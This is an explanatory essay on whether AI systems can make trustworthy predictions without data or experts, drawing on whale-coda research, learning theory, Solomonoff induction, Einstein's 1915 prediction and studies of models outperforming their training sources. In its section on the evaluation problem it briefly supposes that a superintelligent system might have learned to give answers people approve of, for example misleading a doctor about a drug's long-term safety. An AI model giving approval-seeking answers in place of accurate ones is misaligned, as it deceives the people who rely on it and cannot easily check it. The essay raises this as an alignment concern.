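# Can AI Predict Where There Is No Training Data and No Human Expert?

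## What it means to predict without data or experts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make predictions by generalising from examples. Most systems now in wide use learned from examples that people produced: books, websites, computer code, photographs, and ratings of the systems' own answers. This works well where people have left an extensive record or where an expert can check the answers. It is much less clear how well it works where there is neither. Could a system more capable than all human experts combined make predictions there that people should rely on, and what would it need besides human data?

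Sperm whales exchange short bursts of clicks called codas, which biologists have traditionally sorted by the number of clicks and the timing between them. Gašper Beguš and two colleagues trained a neural network to imitate codas and then examined which properties it had learned. These included click count and timing, as expected, but also properties of the sound spectrum (roughly, tone colour) that researchers had not thought meaningful. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) then examined these spectral properties by hand in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*. In 1,214 codas they found two distinct patterns, one with a single resonance near 5,780 hertz and one with two, near 3,757 and 6,579 hertz, with little mixing of the patterns within a coda.

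So AI helped people find structure in recordings that nobody understands, but the purpose of that structure remains unknown. Codas signal which clan a whale belongs to, but nobody has shown that any coda refers to anything, and Beguš and colleagues allow that the two patterns may be a by-product of some mechanism not yet understood. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (October 2026) still describes working out what codas encode as a central goal of the field. If a far stronger system proposed a meaning for a particular coda, there would be no dictionary or expert to check it against.

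### How a model learns to predict

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network. A very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines its output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text (a word or part of a word) by giving a probability to every candidate. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that actually came next, its error is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. The error is 1 bit if *p* was one half, 3 bits if *p* was one eighth, and 0 if the network was certain and right. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. Frontier developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands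 of specialised chips.

Predicting the next word well takes grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, which is why training on this simple task produces capable models. But the model is always scored against what somebody wrote, so if most authors share a mistake, a model that repeats it gets a lower error than one that corrects it.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model tries out answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer, so it misses whatever those people cannot see. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers, for example by running the model's code or checking its arithmetic, and no person has to know the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains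 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer when in use. Models therefore no longer learn only by imitating text, though they still start by doing so.

Models do best on new cases that resemble their training data. Researchers call a case out of distribution when it differs systematically from the examples a model learned from. A case can be new without being out of distribution. For example, nobody has ever written down almost any of the sums of two thirty-digit numbers, but they follow the same pattern as sums that people have written down. Whale codas can present the opposite problem, because recordings that look familiar may come from a source with its own quirks. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026), a statistical study of coda sequences, tests for this by fitting the model without one whole source of recordings and then scoring it on that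 source. This is a harder test than holding back a random handful of codas from every source.

### How capable a superintelligence would be

The question at the top supposes a system that surpasses all human experts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as able as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, so systems that are superhuman in a single field, such as the Go program AlphaGo, don't count.

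To illustrate the bar, they ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group, perhaps working ten times faster. They limit the group to 2010 technology because human ability grows with human tools, and a group with unlimited tools could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

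The definition sets a very high standard for results but does not restrict how an ASI reaches them. Ten thousand scientists with ten years to study whale codas would put microphones in the sea, follow the animals and run playback experiments, and the definition allows an ASI to do the same. It does not imply that a superintelligence could predict things without evidence. Genewein and colleagues insist that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Its measurements would have finite precision and its knowledge would have gaps. Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather would still take real time wherever simulation is not precise enough. Some problems would still take too much computation to solve exactly, and others cannot be solved by any computation. The researchers also concede that these limits reveal little about concrete cases. For example, no system will play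 provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large to search, but approximate methods play extremely well.

On data, they think that getting from AGI to ASI "will likely require transcending human-generated data limits". Their immediate reason is that models are outgrowing the supply of good text, and they cite an estimate that it will run out later this decade. A shortage would show only that there isn't enough text, not that text lacks anything a superintelligence would need. They separately discuss a stronger worry, the abstraction barrier, which is the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human products cannot get beyond human concepts.

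Prominent researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news outlet Transformer, covers several of them. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says that making language models bigger will not produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field is back in an "age of research" in which size alone is no longer enough. Others are betting on systems that learn from their own experience, as David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed. Transformer also reports little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, so the burden of proof seems to lie with those who think it will.

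### Four situations that "no data" can describe

People who argue about whether AI can predict "without data" often mean different things by the phrase. It can describe at least four situations, which differ in what is missing and in what is left to check an answer against. The later sections use this division and these names.

| Situation | What is missing | What is left | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
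| Known rules | Human examples | Exact rules that decide whether an answer is right | A new board game, an unproved theorem |
| Known laws | Observations | Laws of nature good enough to calculate with | A molecule nobody has made |
| Uninterpreted data | Concepts and experts | Plenty of raw recordings or measurements | Sperm whale codas |
| No data, no laws | Observations and governing laws | Analogy and general assumptions | A society of superintelligent systems |

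The lack of human examples matters least when the rules are known. A program given the rules of a game nobody has played can play against itself and learn from which side wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go this way. An unproved theorem is similar, because a proof checker can check a proposed proof line by line even if no mathematician has thought of it. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. The rules determine every answer in principle, but searching for it may take more computation than is feasible.

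Nobody has observed a molecule that doesn't exist yet, but quantum mechanics applies to it, so chemists can calculate some of its properties. They can also run many of these calculations and train a faster model on the results. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 140 million such calculations on about 83 million molecular systems, which took billions of processor-core hours. For *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models*, Gharakhanyan, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2025) used a computer to generate over 230,000 random crystal structures from about 50,000 organic molecules. They then calculated how each structure would settle towards a lower-energy arrangement and collected over 27 million structures along the way, without having to grow any crystals.

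The rules of chess define what a win is, but a calculation about a crystal can be wrong. Both datasets rest on density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave, and a model trained on its output learns its errors too. Somebody eventually has to make the crystal and measure it to check the prediction.

Some data is plentiful but uninterpreted. Whale recordings are an example, and a model can predict them to some extent. *Music of the Deep* (2026) sorts codas into 32 acoustic forms and tests whether knowing the previous two codas, instead of only the last one, helps to predict the next. Knowing both improves prediction by 0.090 bits per coda, a small gain that falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0625) with only four separate pools of recordings to compare. Against shuffled sequences that keep every pair of neighbouring codas intact, the gain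 drops to 0.0156 bits.

If the gain had been ten times larger, the model would be good at predicting which sound comes next, and anyone could confirm this by listening to the next sound. But even superhuman accuracy would not reveal what the whales are communicating, if anything, because answering that question requires concepts that nobody has. The predictions might well give researchers better places to look, though, as the imitation network did.

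The clearest examples of prediction with neither data nor laws come from the future of AI itself. Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. There is no historical precedent for fitting a forecasting model, they note, so progress might explode, fizzle out or do anything in between. They also leave open what a society of superintelligent systems would look like. It might be one vast collective of near-identical copies, a market of specialists, or a population living mostly inside a simulated world. These are guesses by well-informed people, and it is hard to say what would make one guess better than another.

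Questions can move between these situations. Once some AI research is automated, for example, researchers can collect data on it. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a follow-up essay from November, describes the period beyond AGI as shifting from a subject of philosophical speculation towards one of empirical research. Forecasts about the early stages of automated research may soon have data behind them, but forecasts about the society that eventually follows probably won't.

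### Being right once and being reliable

In any of the four situations, a system might make a correct prediction by chance. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. A correct prediction is little evidence of skill until we know how many others the same source made and how those turned out.

Reliability means being right regularly over some range of cases. To act sensibly on a prediction, people also need to know how reliable its source is. The usual measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them occur. Calibration alone isn't enough. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry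 an umbrella.

Calibration is measured on past cases whose outcomes somebody could observe, so it may not carry over to cases that are out of distribution. Forecasts of AI progress are a small-scale example of this problem. Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws, curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, have extrapolated remarkably well to much larger models of the same family but have failed in other settings. Nobody could tell from the successes alone where the laws would stop working. Language models have a further handicap, because the text they learn from carries no labels for how uncertain each statement is. Genewein and colleagues connect this to hallucination, the confident production of false statements, which is less of a problem in newer models but still occurs.

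The subject concerns researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people may have to act on answers they cannot check. Today an expert can usually catch a bad answer, given time. *From AGI to ASI* uses the term "evaluation problem" for the lack of a general way to score systems once they pass the level where comparison with humans works. For example, a superintelligent system might predict that a new drug will be safe over thirty years of use. If no simulation is precise enough to check this, the direct test takes thirty years, but patients need a decision now. The prediction could be right, it could be an honest mistake, or the system could have learned in training to give answers that people approve of. The doctor might not be able to tell which when making the decision.

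## Why every prediction needs prior assumptions

Someone who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 expects the next house to be number 4. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses a similar example to show that this expectation goes beyond the evidence. The numbers could also follow a different pattern, 1 and then the primes, which would make the next house number 5. Both patterns fit the first three houses, and people choose 4 because of an assumption they held before they saw them. Researchers call such an assumption a prior, or an inductive bias. Any prediction about an unobserved case needs one, no matter how intelligent the predictor is.

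### Why data cannot settle an unseen case

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the problem with a learner that has to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

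Suppose the learner has tried all four cold kinds of bowl and the hot kind that is dull and odourless, and none of these five was tasty. This rules out 248 of the 256 rules. The eight rules left all fit these results, but they give different predictions for the three kinds the learner hasn't tried.

| Rule that fits all five bowls | Hot, dull, smelly | Hot, bright, odourless | Hot, bright, smelly |
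|---|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | no | no | no |
| Only hot, bright, smelly bowls are tasty | no | no | yes |
| Only hot, bright, odourless bowls are tasty | no | yes | no |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty | no | yes | yes |
| Only hot, dull, smelly bowls are tasty | yes | no | no |
| All hot, smelly bowls are tasty | yes | no | yes |
| Hot bowls are tasty if they are bright or smelly, but not both | yes | yes | no |
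| Hot bowls are tasty if they are bright, smelly or both | yes | yes | yes |

A learner that predicts "not tasty" for all three gets three right under one of these rules, two right under three of them, one right under another three, and none right under the last, for a total of 12 correct answers out of 24. Any other set of predictions also scores 12, because each untried kind is tasty under four of the rules and not tasty under the other four. After trying a sixth kind, the learner would still find each of the other two tasty under half of the remaining rules.

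### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. If we average over all possible rules, weighted equally, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data. With two possible answers, that error is one half. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for any number of answers. With ten, every algorithm is wrong nine times out of ten on average.

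Some of the consequences are absurd. Cross-validation is a common way to choose between learning methods. It holds back part of the data, tests every method on it and keeps the one that does best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) points out that keeping the method that does *worst* would work equally well under the theorem's averaging. No scientist would do this, so either scientists are making a mistake or the averaging does not describe the world they work in.

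The second explanation is much more plausible. Giving every rule equal weight isn't neutral, because it assumes that nothing anyone has seen bears on anything they haven't seen. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the sky has been blue for a thousand years, yet under equal weights it is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. So the theorem describes a universe where learning is impossible, and it doesn't show that all algorithms do equally well in ours.

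Wolpert agrees that the theorem does not recommend equal weights. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the problems it is used on. Saying "the real world isn't uniform" doesn't help anyone choose an algorithm, because the world could depart from uniformity in a way that favours a rival algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning situations at all. They also reply that Wolpert has no better justification for the uniform average than his critics have for theirs, so the dispute is mostly about who has to justify their assumptions.

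Both sides can accept a weaker result that needs no averaging. Any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. This would also be true of a superintelligence that learned from data by a fixed procedure. Its assumptions might be much better than people's, but it would still need them.

### Solomonoff's remedy

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a general-purpose prior in 1964. It includes every hypothesis that a computer could calculate but gives simpler ones more weight. Its measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis. A hypothesis ν (the Greek letter nu) starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

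When data arrives, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it a high probability. The prediction is the weighted average of what all the hypotheses imply. In the oatmeal example, "no bowl is tasty" would normally need a shorter program than "hot bowls are tasty if they are bright or smelly, but not both", so the eight surviving rules would no longer be tied.

Wolpert's objection applies here too, because a preference for short programs is still an assumption. But some evidence suggests that it suits the world we live in. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compressed the labels of a range of real datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still learned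 well enough for the researchers to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new cases. Even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple continuations of number sequences.

These results help explain why one kind of network works in so many fields. But all the datasets came from fields where people had already collected data and found something to predict, so the results are weaker evidence about fields that nobody has studied.

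### Few errors in total, but no promise about the next one

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method makes only a limited amount of error, however long it runs. For a source that produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the bound in this form (with the notation slightly simplified here):

E[ Σₜ (Mₜ − μₜ)² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

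- μ (mu) is the true source. It has to be computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities.
- μₜ is the true probability that symbol number *t* is a 1, given all the symbols before it.
- Mₜ is the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to the same event.
- Σₜ adds up the squared differences over all positions *t*, without end.
- E takes the average over all the sequences that the source might produce.
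- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

If a source has a program of 1,000 bits, the total squared error over an infinite number of predictions is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so on average no more than about 1,386 predictions can be that far off. The method assumes only that the source is computable.

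The guarantee for Solomonoff induction is weaker when only part of the data follows a pattern. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the rest can be anything. The error on the predictable bits still shrinks towards zero. But for some patterns of this general kind, the sum of the errors grows without limit, although the sum of their squares stays finite. Most real records probably also mix predictable and unpredictable parts.

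The bound also doesn't specify when the errors will happen, so, as Hutter (2007) notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, it gives no guarantee about the next case after a fixed number of observations. Hutter also derives a bound on future errors, which depends on the length of the shortest program for the source that can use the past data as input. If the source keeps repeating one complicated image, one observation is enough, because the program then only has to copy the image from the past data. If the future differs greatly from the past, the past data hardly shortens the program, and nearly all the errors may still be to come.

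With no data, the method's prediction is its prior, which depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure program length. A rule that takes one instruction in one language may take a thousand in another. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other through an interpreter, so program lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. This fixed difference hardly matters after millions of observations, but it can determine the prediction when there are none. Hutter concedes that predictions for short sequences "can be arbitrary".

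His remedy is to feed in all existing scientific knowledge before asking for a prediction. The input is then so long that the choice of language matters much less. Genewein and colleagues also think the choice may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data from interesting sources as possible. Both proposals are sensible, but they work by adding data. They allow prediction without observations from the new domain if observations from other domains are relevant to it.

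### What happens when the ideal is out of reach

No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff's method exactly. A program can approach them from below by trying more and more hypotheses, but it can never determine how close it is.

The same limit applies to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff's prior. AIXI chooses whichever actions have the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all computable environments with simpler ones weighted more heavily. It explores when the information is likely to pay off later. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper limit of superintelligence, and even this limit has a prior built in. AIXI is the best agent on average under that prior, and other agents can beat it in particular environments. It also considers only computable environments, although AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains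 a second AIXI falls outside all of its hypotheses. (A 2025 extension of the theory deals with this case.)

Real systems can only approximate such ideals, and the approximation matters most in unusual environments. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) start from an earlier result that a network trained perfectly to predict sequences from many tasks will predict like a Bayesian whose prior is the mix of tasks in its training data. A language model's training data therefore largely serves as its prior. Li and Teng ask what happens when training works almost perfectly.

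A shortfall that is small when averaged over the training mix can be disastrous in a particular rare environment. Suppose an ideal predictor gives some opening stretch of data a probability of one in a million. A flawed copy makes identical predictions everywhere else, but after this opening it makes its next 10,000 predictions by tossing a coin. Its average shortfall is at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits, too small to notice in a test score. But in an environment that always begins with that opening, all 10,000 of those predictions are blind guesses.

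In general, the extra error can grow in proportion to η/w, where η (eta) is the average shortfall in bits and w is the weight of the environment in the prior. Li and Teng prove that nobody can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor. They also show that the extra error stays limited if, for some fixed number C, no environment becomes more than C times as common in use as it was in training. No value of C works for an environment that had no weight in training. I think this is the most useful part of the theory for current systems, since it shows how a model could have excellent average scores and still be unreliable where nobody has data to check it.

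### Moving to a new domain

A preference for simplicity can also mislead a learner whose data covers only part of a domain. Lattimore and Hutter take the 16 strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and label each with its first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", and it fails on all eight of the others. If coin tosses had decided which strings the learner saw, it would very likely have found the right rule. (With so few strings the result depends somewhat on the reference machine, but this effect disappears in larger versions.)

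In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a widely used bound on how badly such a move can go. It concerns a classifier *h* that learned in a source domain S and now has to work in a target domain T. In the form given by *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), with λ (lambda) for the last term, it reads:

error in T ≤ error in S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

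The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the inputs of the two domains are. Two classifiers that the training method could have produced may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. Half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error across S and T that any single available classifier could achieve. It is small if one classifier can do well in both domains.

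Researchers can estimate the error in S from labelled examples and the divergence from unlabelled examples of both domains. To estimate λ, they need labelled examples from T, because λ depends on how often classifiers are wrong there.

Suppose we knew that certain sperm whale codas were greetings and others were warnings, and we trained a perfect classifier on one clan. Suppose also that a second clan makes the same sounds equally often, but with the two meanings swapped. The error in S and the divergence are both 0, but the classifier is wrong about every coda of the second clan. Any classifier that does well on one clan does correspondingly badly on the other, so λ is 1, the highest value it can take here. More unlabelled recordings would not reveal the swap through the bound, because the two clans' recordings would look the same.

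In practice, researchers usually assume that λ is small, as *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) questions whether the bound guarantees much under that assumption. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers a method for estimating λ, but it requires some labels from the target domain, so it can't be used where there are none. If there are no recordings or measurements from the target domain either, the divergence is also unknown.

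This does not mean that predictions about new domains usually fail. λ may well be small, and there are often good reasons to think so, but those reasons have to come from knowledge of how the two domains are related.

### How Einstein predicted the bending of starlight

Physics provides a famous case in which that knowledge was good enough. In November 1915 Albert Einstein used his new theory of gravity, general relativity, to calculate how much the Sun bends the light of a star behind it. For a ray that passes at distance R from the Sun's centre, the angle is

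4GM / (c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and c is the speed of light. For a ray that just grazes the Sun, R is the Sun's radius, about 6.96 × 10⁸ metres. GM is about 1.327 × 10²⁰ and c² about 8.988 × 10¹⁶ in metres and seconds, so the angle comes to 8.49 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 1.75 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The predicted shift is about the width of a two-centimetre coin seen from 2.4 kilometres away.

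Newton's theory gives half as much, about 0.87 arcseconds, if light falls like any other fast-moving particle. According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), Henry Cavendish calculated this bending around 1784, and Johann von Soldner did so in 1803. The other half comes from the curvature of space near the Sun, which has no counterpart in Newton's theory.

No one had managed to measure the bending by 1915. *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (2020) recounts that the astronomer Erwin Freundlich had asked a colleague, Charles Perrine, whether old eclipse photographs could be used for the purpose. So Einstein had no data on the effect he was predicting, but he had plenty of other things to rely on:

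- **Evidence about falling bodies.** Objects of different materials fall at the same rate, which led Einstein to treat gravity and acceleration as locally equivalent. If light looks bent to an observer who is accelerating, gravity should bend it too.
- **Established physics.** The new theory had to agree with special relativity where gravity is negligible, and with Newton's theory where gravity is weak and things move slowly. This excluded a great many alternatives.
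- **Measured constants.** Astronomers and physicists had already determined the Sun's mass and radius and the speed of light.
- **Mathematics.** Bernhard Riemann and others had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier.
- **A preference for simple, general laws.** Einstein wanted equations that take the same form in every system of coordinates, and he chose among the simplest ones available.
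- **An independent check.** Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. As *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) relates, Einstein calculated this figure from his theory and got the right answer.

Hutter uses the Mercury check to discuss whether an old fact can support a new theory, since the observations were decades old and a theorist could have built the theory around them. With a simplicity prior, a hypothesis with details added to match the evidence needs a longer program and so starts with less weight. General relativity had no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to get 43 arcseconds per century, so the Mercury observations counted strongly in its favour.

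He was still assuming that light near the Sun obeys the same laws as planets and falling bodies or, in terms of the domain-shift bound, that λ was small. To test this, astronomers had to photograph stars near the edge of the Sun, which is possible only when the Moon covers it. Two British expeditions did so during the eclipse of 29 May 1919 and compared their measurements with three predictions: no bending, the Newtonian amount and Einstein's amount. Their combined results were slightly above Einstein's figure and, according to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity*, ruled out the other two.

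This successful prediction was not Einstein's first attempt. In 1911, before he had the full theory, he used the equivalence of gravity and acceleration to calculate 0.83 arcseconds, less than half the correct value. He had good reasons for that prediction too. By the end of 1915, Mercury's orbit gave people grounds for preferring the new figure, but only photographs of the stars settled the matter.

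## How models trained on human text can outperform its authors

A language model's training data largely serves as its prior, and most of that data is text that people wrote. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, objects that many respected people still describe AI as mere mimicry. If AI only imitated people, and an imitation couldn't be better than the original, a model trained only on text could never make a better prediction than the best-informed person who contributed to that text.

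### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Language models are trained to predict text, which can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply the primes. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what comes next, which is far harder.

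Predicting mistakes is also different from making them. Someone who knows a friend well enough to predict which words the friend will misspell may be an excellent speller.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a medical example. A doctor's report describes a patient's confusion and tremors, then gives the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor copied the number from a test result, but a model predicting the report has to infer it from the symptoms. Over many reports, training therefore rewards knowledge of medicine as well as of how doctors write.

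A second page, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, describes a hypothetical model trained on texts up to 1601 that has to predict the positions of Mars in Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe measured these positions carefully but never found the laws behind them, which Johannes Kepler later discovered using Brahe's data. The better the model could work out when Mars would appear to reverse course across the sky, the lower its error would be. Its training would therefore reward an understanding of planetary motion that Brahe lacked.

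Both examples depend on people having observed something and written down what they saw. Their text can contain patterns that they never noticed. No one has recorded what a sperm whale coda means, so however well a model learns to predict human text, it won't find the answer written there.

Critics commenting on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a training task can reward superhuman ability without any network acquiring it. They also doubted his comparison between predicting text and "being an actual human", since the tasks people face have no upper limit of difficulty either. These objections don't refute his narrower claim that the training error keeps rewarding improvement after a model has passed human level. How far a real model gets is an empirical question, and the companion page mentions models that were trained on orbits but failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

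### Averaging out individual errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which a model outperforms everyone who produced its data, which they call transcendence. They first prove that this can't happen in one simple case. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a model that gives each answer in exactly the same proportion as the experts will score their average, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

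But a model doesn't have to answer in the same proportions. It produces a probability for each possible answer, and a setting called the temperature, τ (tau), controls how the program chooses among them. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose 40 per cent of players find the good move in a chess position, and the rest split evenly among six different blunders, 10 per cent each. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the probability rises to 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²), or about 73 per cent. Near 0, the model almost always plays the good move. A low temperature works like a vote among the players, which the good move wins even though most of them got the position wrong.

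Voting can help a great deal. Take eleven advisers who answer yes-or-no questions, each right 60 per cent of the time, with errors that are independent of one another. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* advisers out of eleven. Adding this up for *k* = 6 to 11 gives 0.753, so the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers it would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

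Now suppose all eleven advisers learned from the same faulty textbook and are wrong about the same 40 per cent of questions. The majority is right 60 per cent of the time, no better than any one of them. The vote is also unanimous on every question they get wrong, so disagreement can't be used to spot the errors. If the errors are independent but each adviser is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting makes the result worse, and the majority is right in only about 25 per cent of cases. Shared errors matter for questions without data because people who have never observed something often get their beliefs about it from the same few sources.

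#### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the voting idea on games from Lichess, a free chess website, using a source of about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model was a small network with 50 million weights that received games only as text, with the moves and the final result but no board, rules or player ratings.

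The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the first model's rating is nearer 1450 elsewhere in the paper. They exceeded their training caps only at low temperatures. Even at 1450, the first model would be 450 points above its cap. By the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage would be expected to score more than nine points out of ten, so the model was much stronger than anybody whose games it had learned from.

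The improvement came mainly from relatively few positions. Compared with a temperature of 1, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random slips. To check, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, and found less variation in the datasets with higher caps.

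This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three datasets, and the check leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so the limit may have come partly from the network, which was small and had to play without being given the board position.

Lowering the temperature also improved several language models' scores on a reading test, so the effect isn't limited to chess. But removing errors only helps if someone has already played the good move, and Zhang and colleagues are clear that it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

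### Choosing the right expert

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if it learns whose answers to follow. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill selection". It depends on people writing more about what they know than about what they don't.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 50 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 70 per cent on an equal mix of the two. If the lawyer writes 80 per cent of the legal texts and the doctor 80 per cent of the medical ones, a model that gives their answers in those proportions scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent in both subjects. If they write equally about both subjects, the model scores 70 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the texts on the other's subject, it scores 58 per cent.

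For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can outperform both only if

E[ (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) ] > 0

where *r* is how well each expert does on a question, *g* is the probability that a text on that question came from that expert, and E is the average over questions. In other words, the better expert on a question should usually also be the one who writes more about it.

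Researchers tested this by taking the structure of a real network of facts and replacing the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have seen the facts before. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs for a model to learn from. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas, the model answered almost every question correctly, even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

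In another version, the experts had no specialities and each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts. A model trained on 100 of them still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any one question, and the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong answers. Real errors are rarely this scattered, so the researchers treat selection separately.

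### Combining what different people know

The third mechanism can produce answers nobody has given. One person may know which country a certain poet comes from, and another may know that country's capital, while nobody knows both. A model that has learned both facts could name the capital of the poet's country. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization.

For this test, the researchers trained a model with a billion weights on single facts from the simulated experts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's area. They then asked it two-step questions for which no expert knew both steps. The model answered 34 per cent correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple method that guesses based on which names and relations occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts in training raised the model's score to 37 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate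 step first, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

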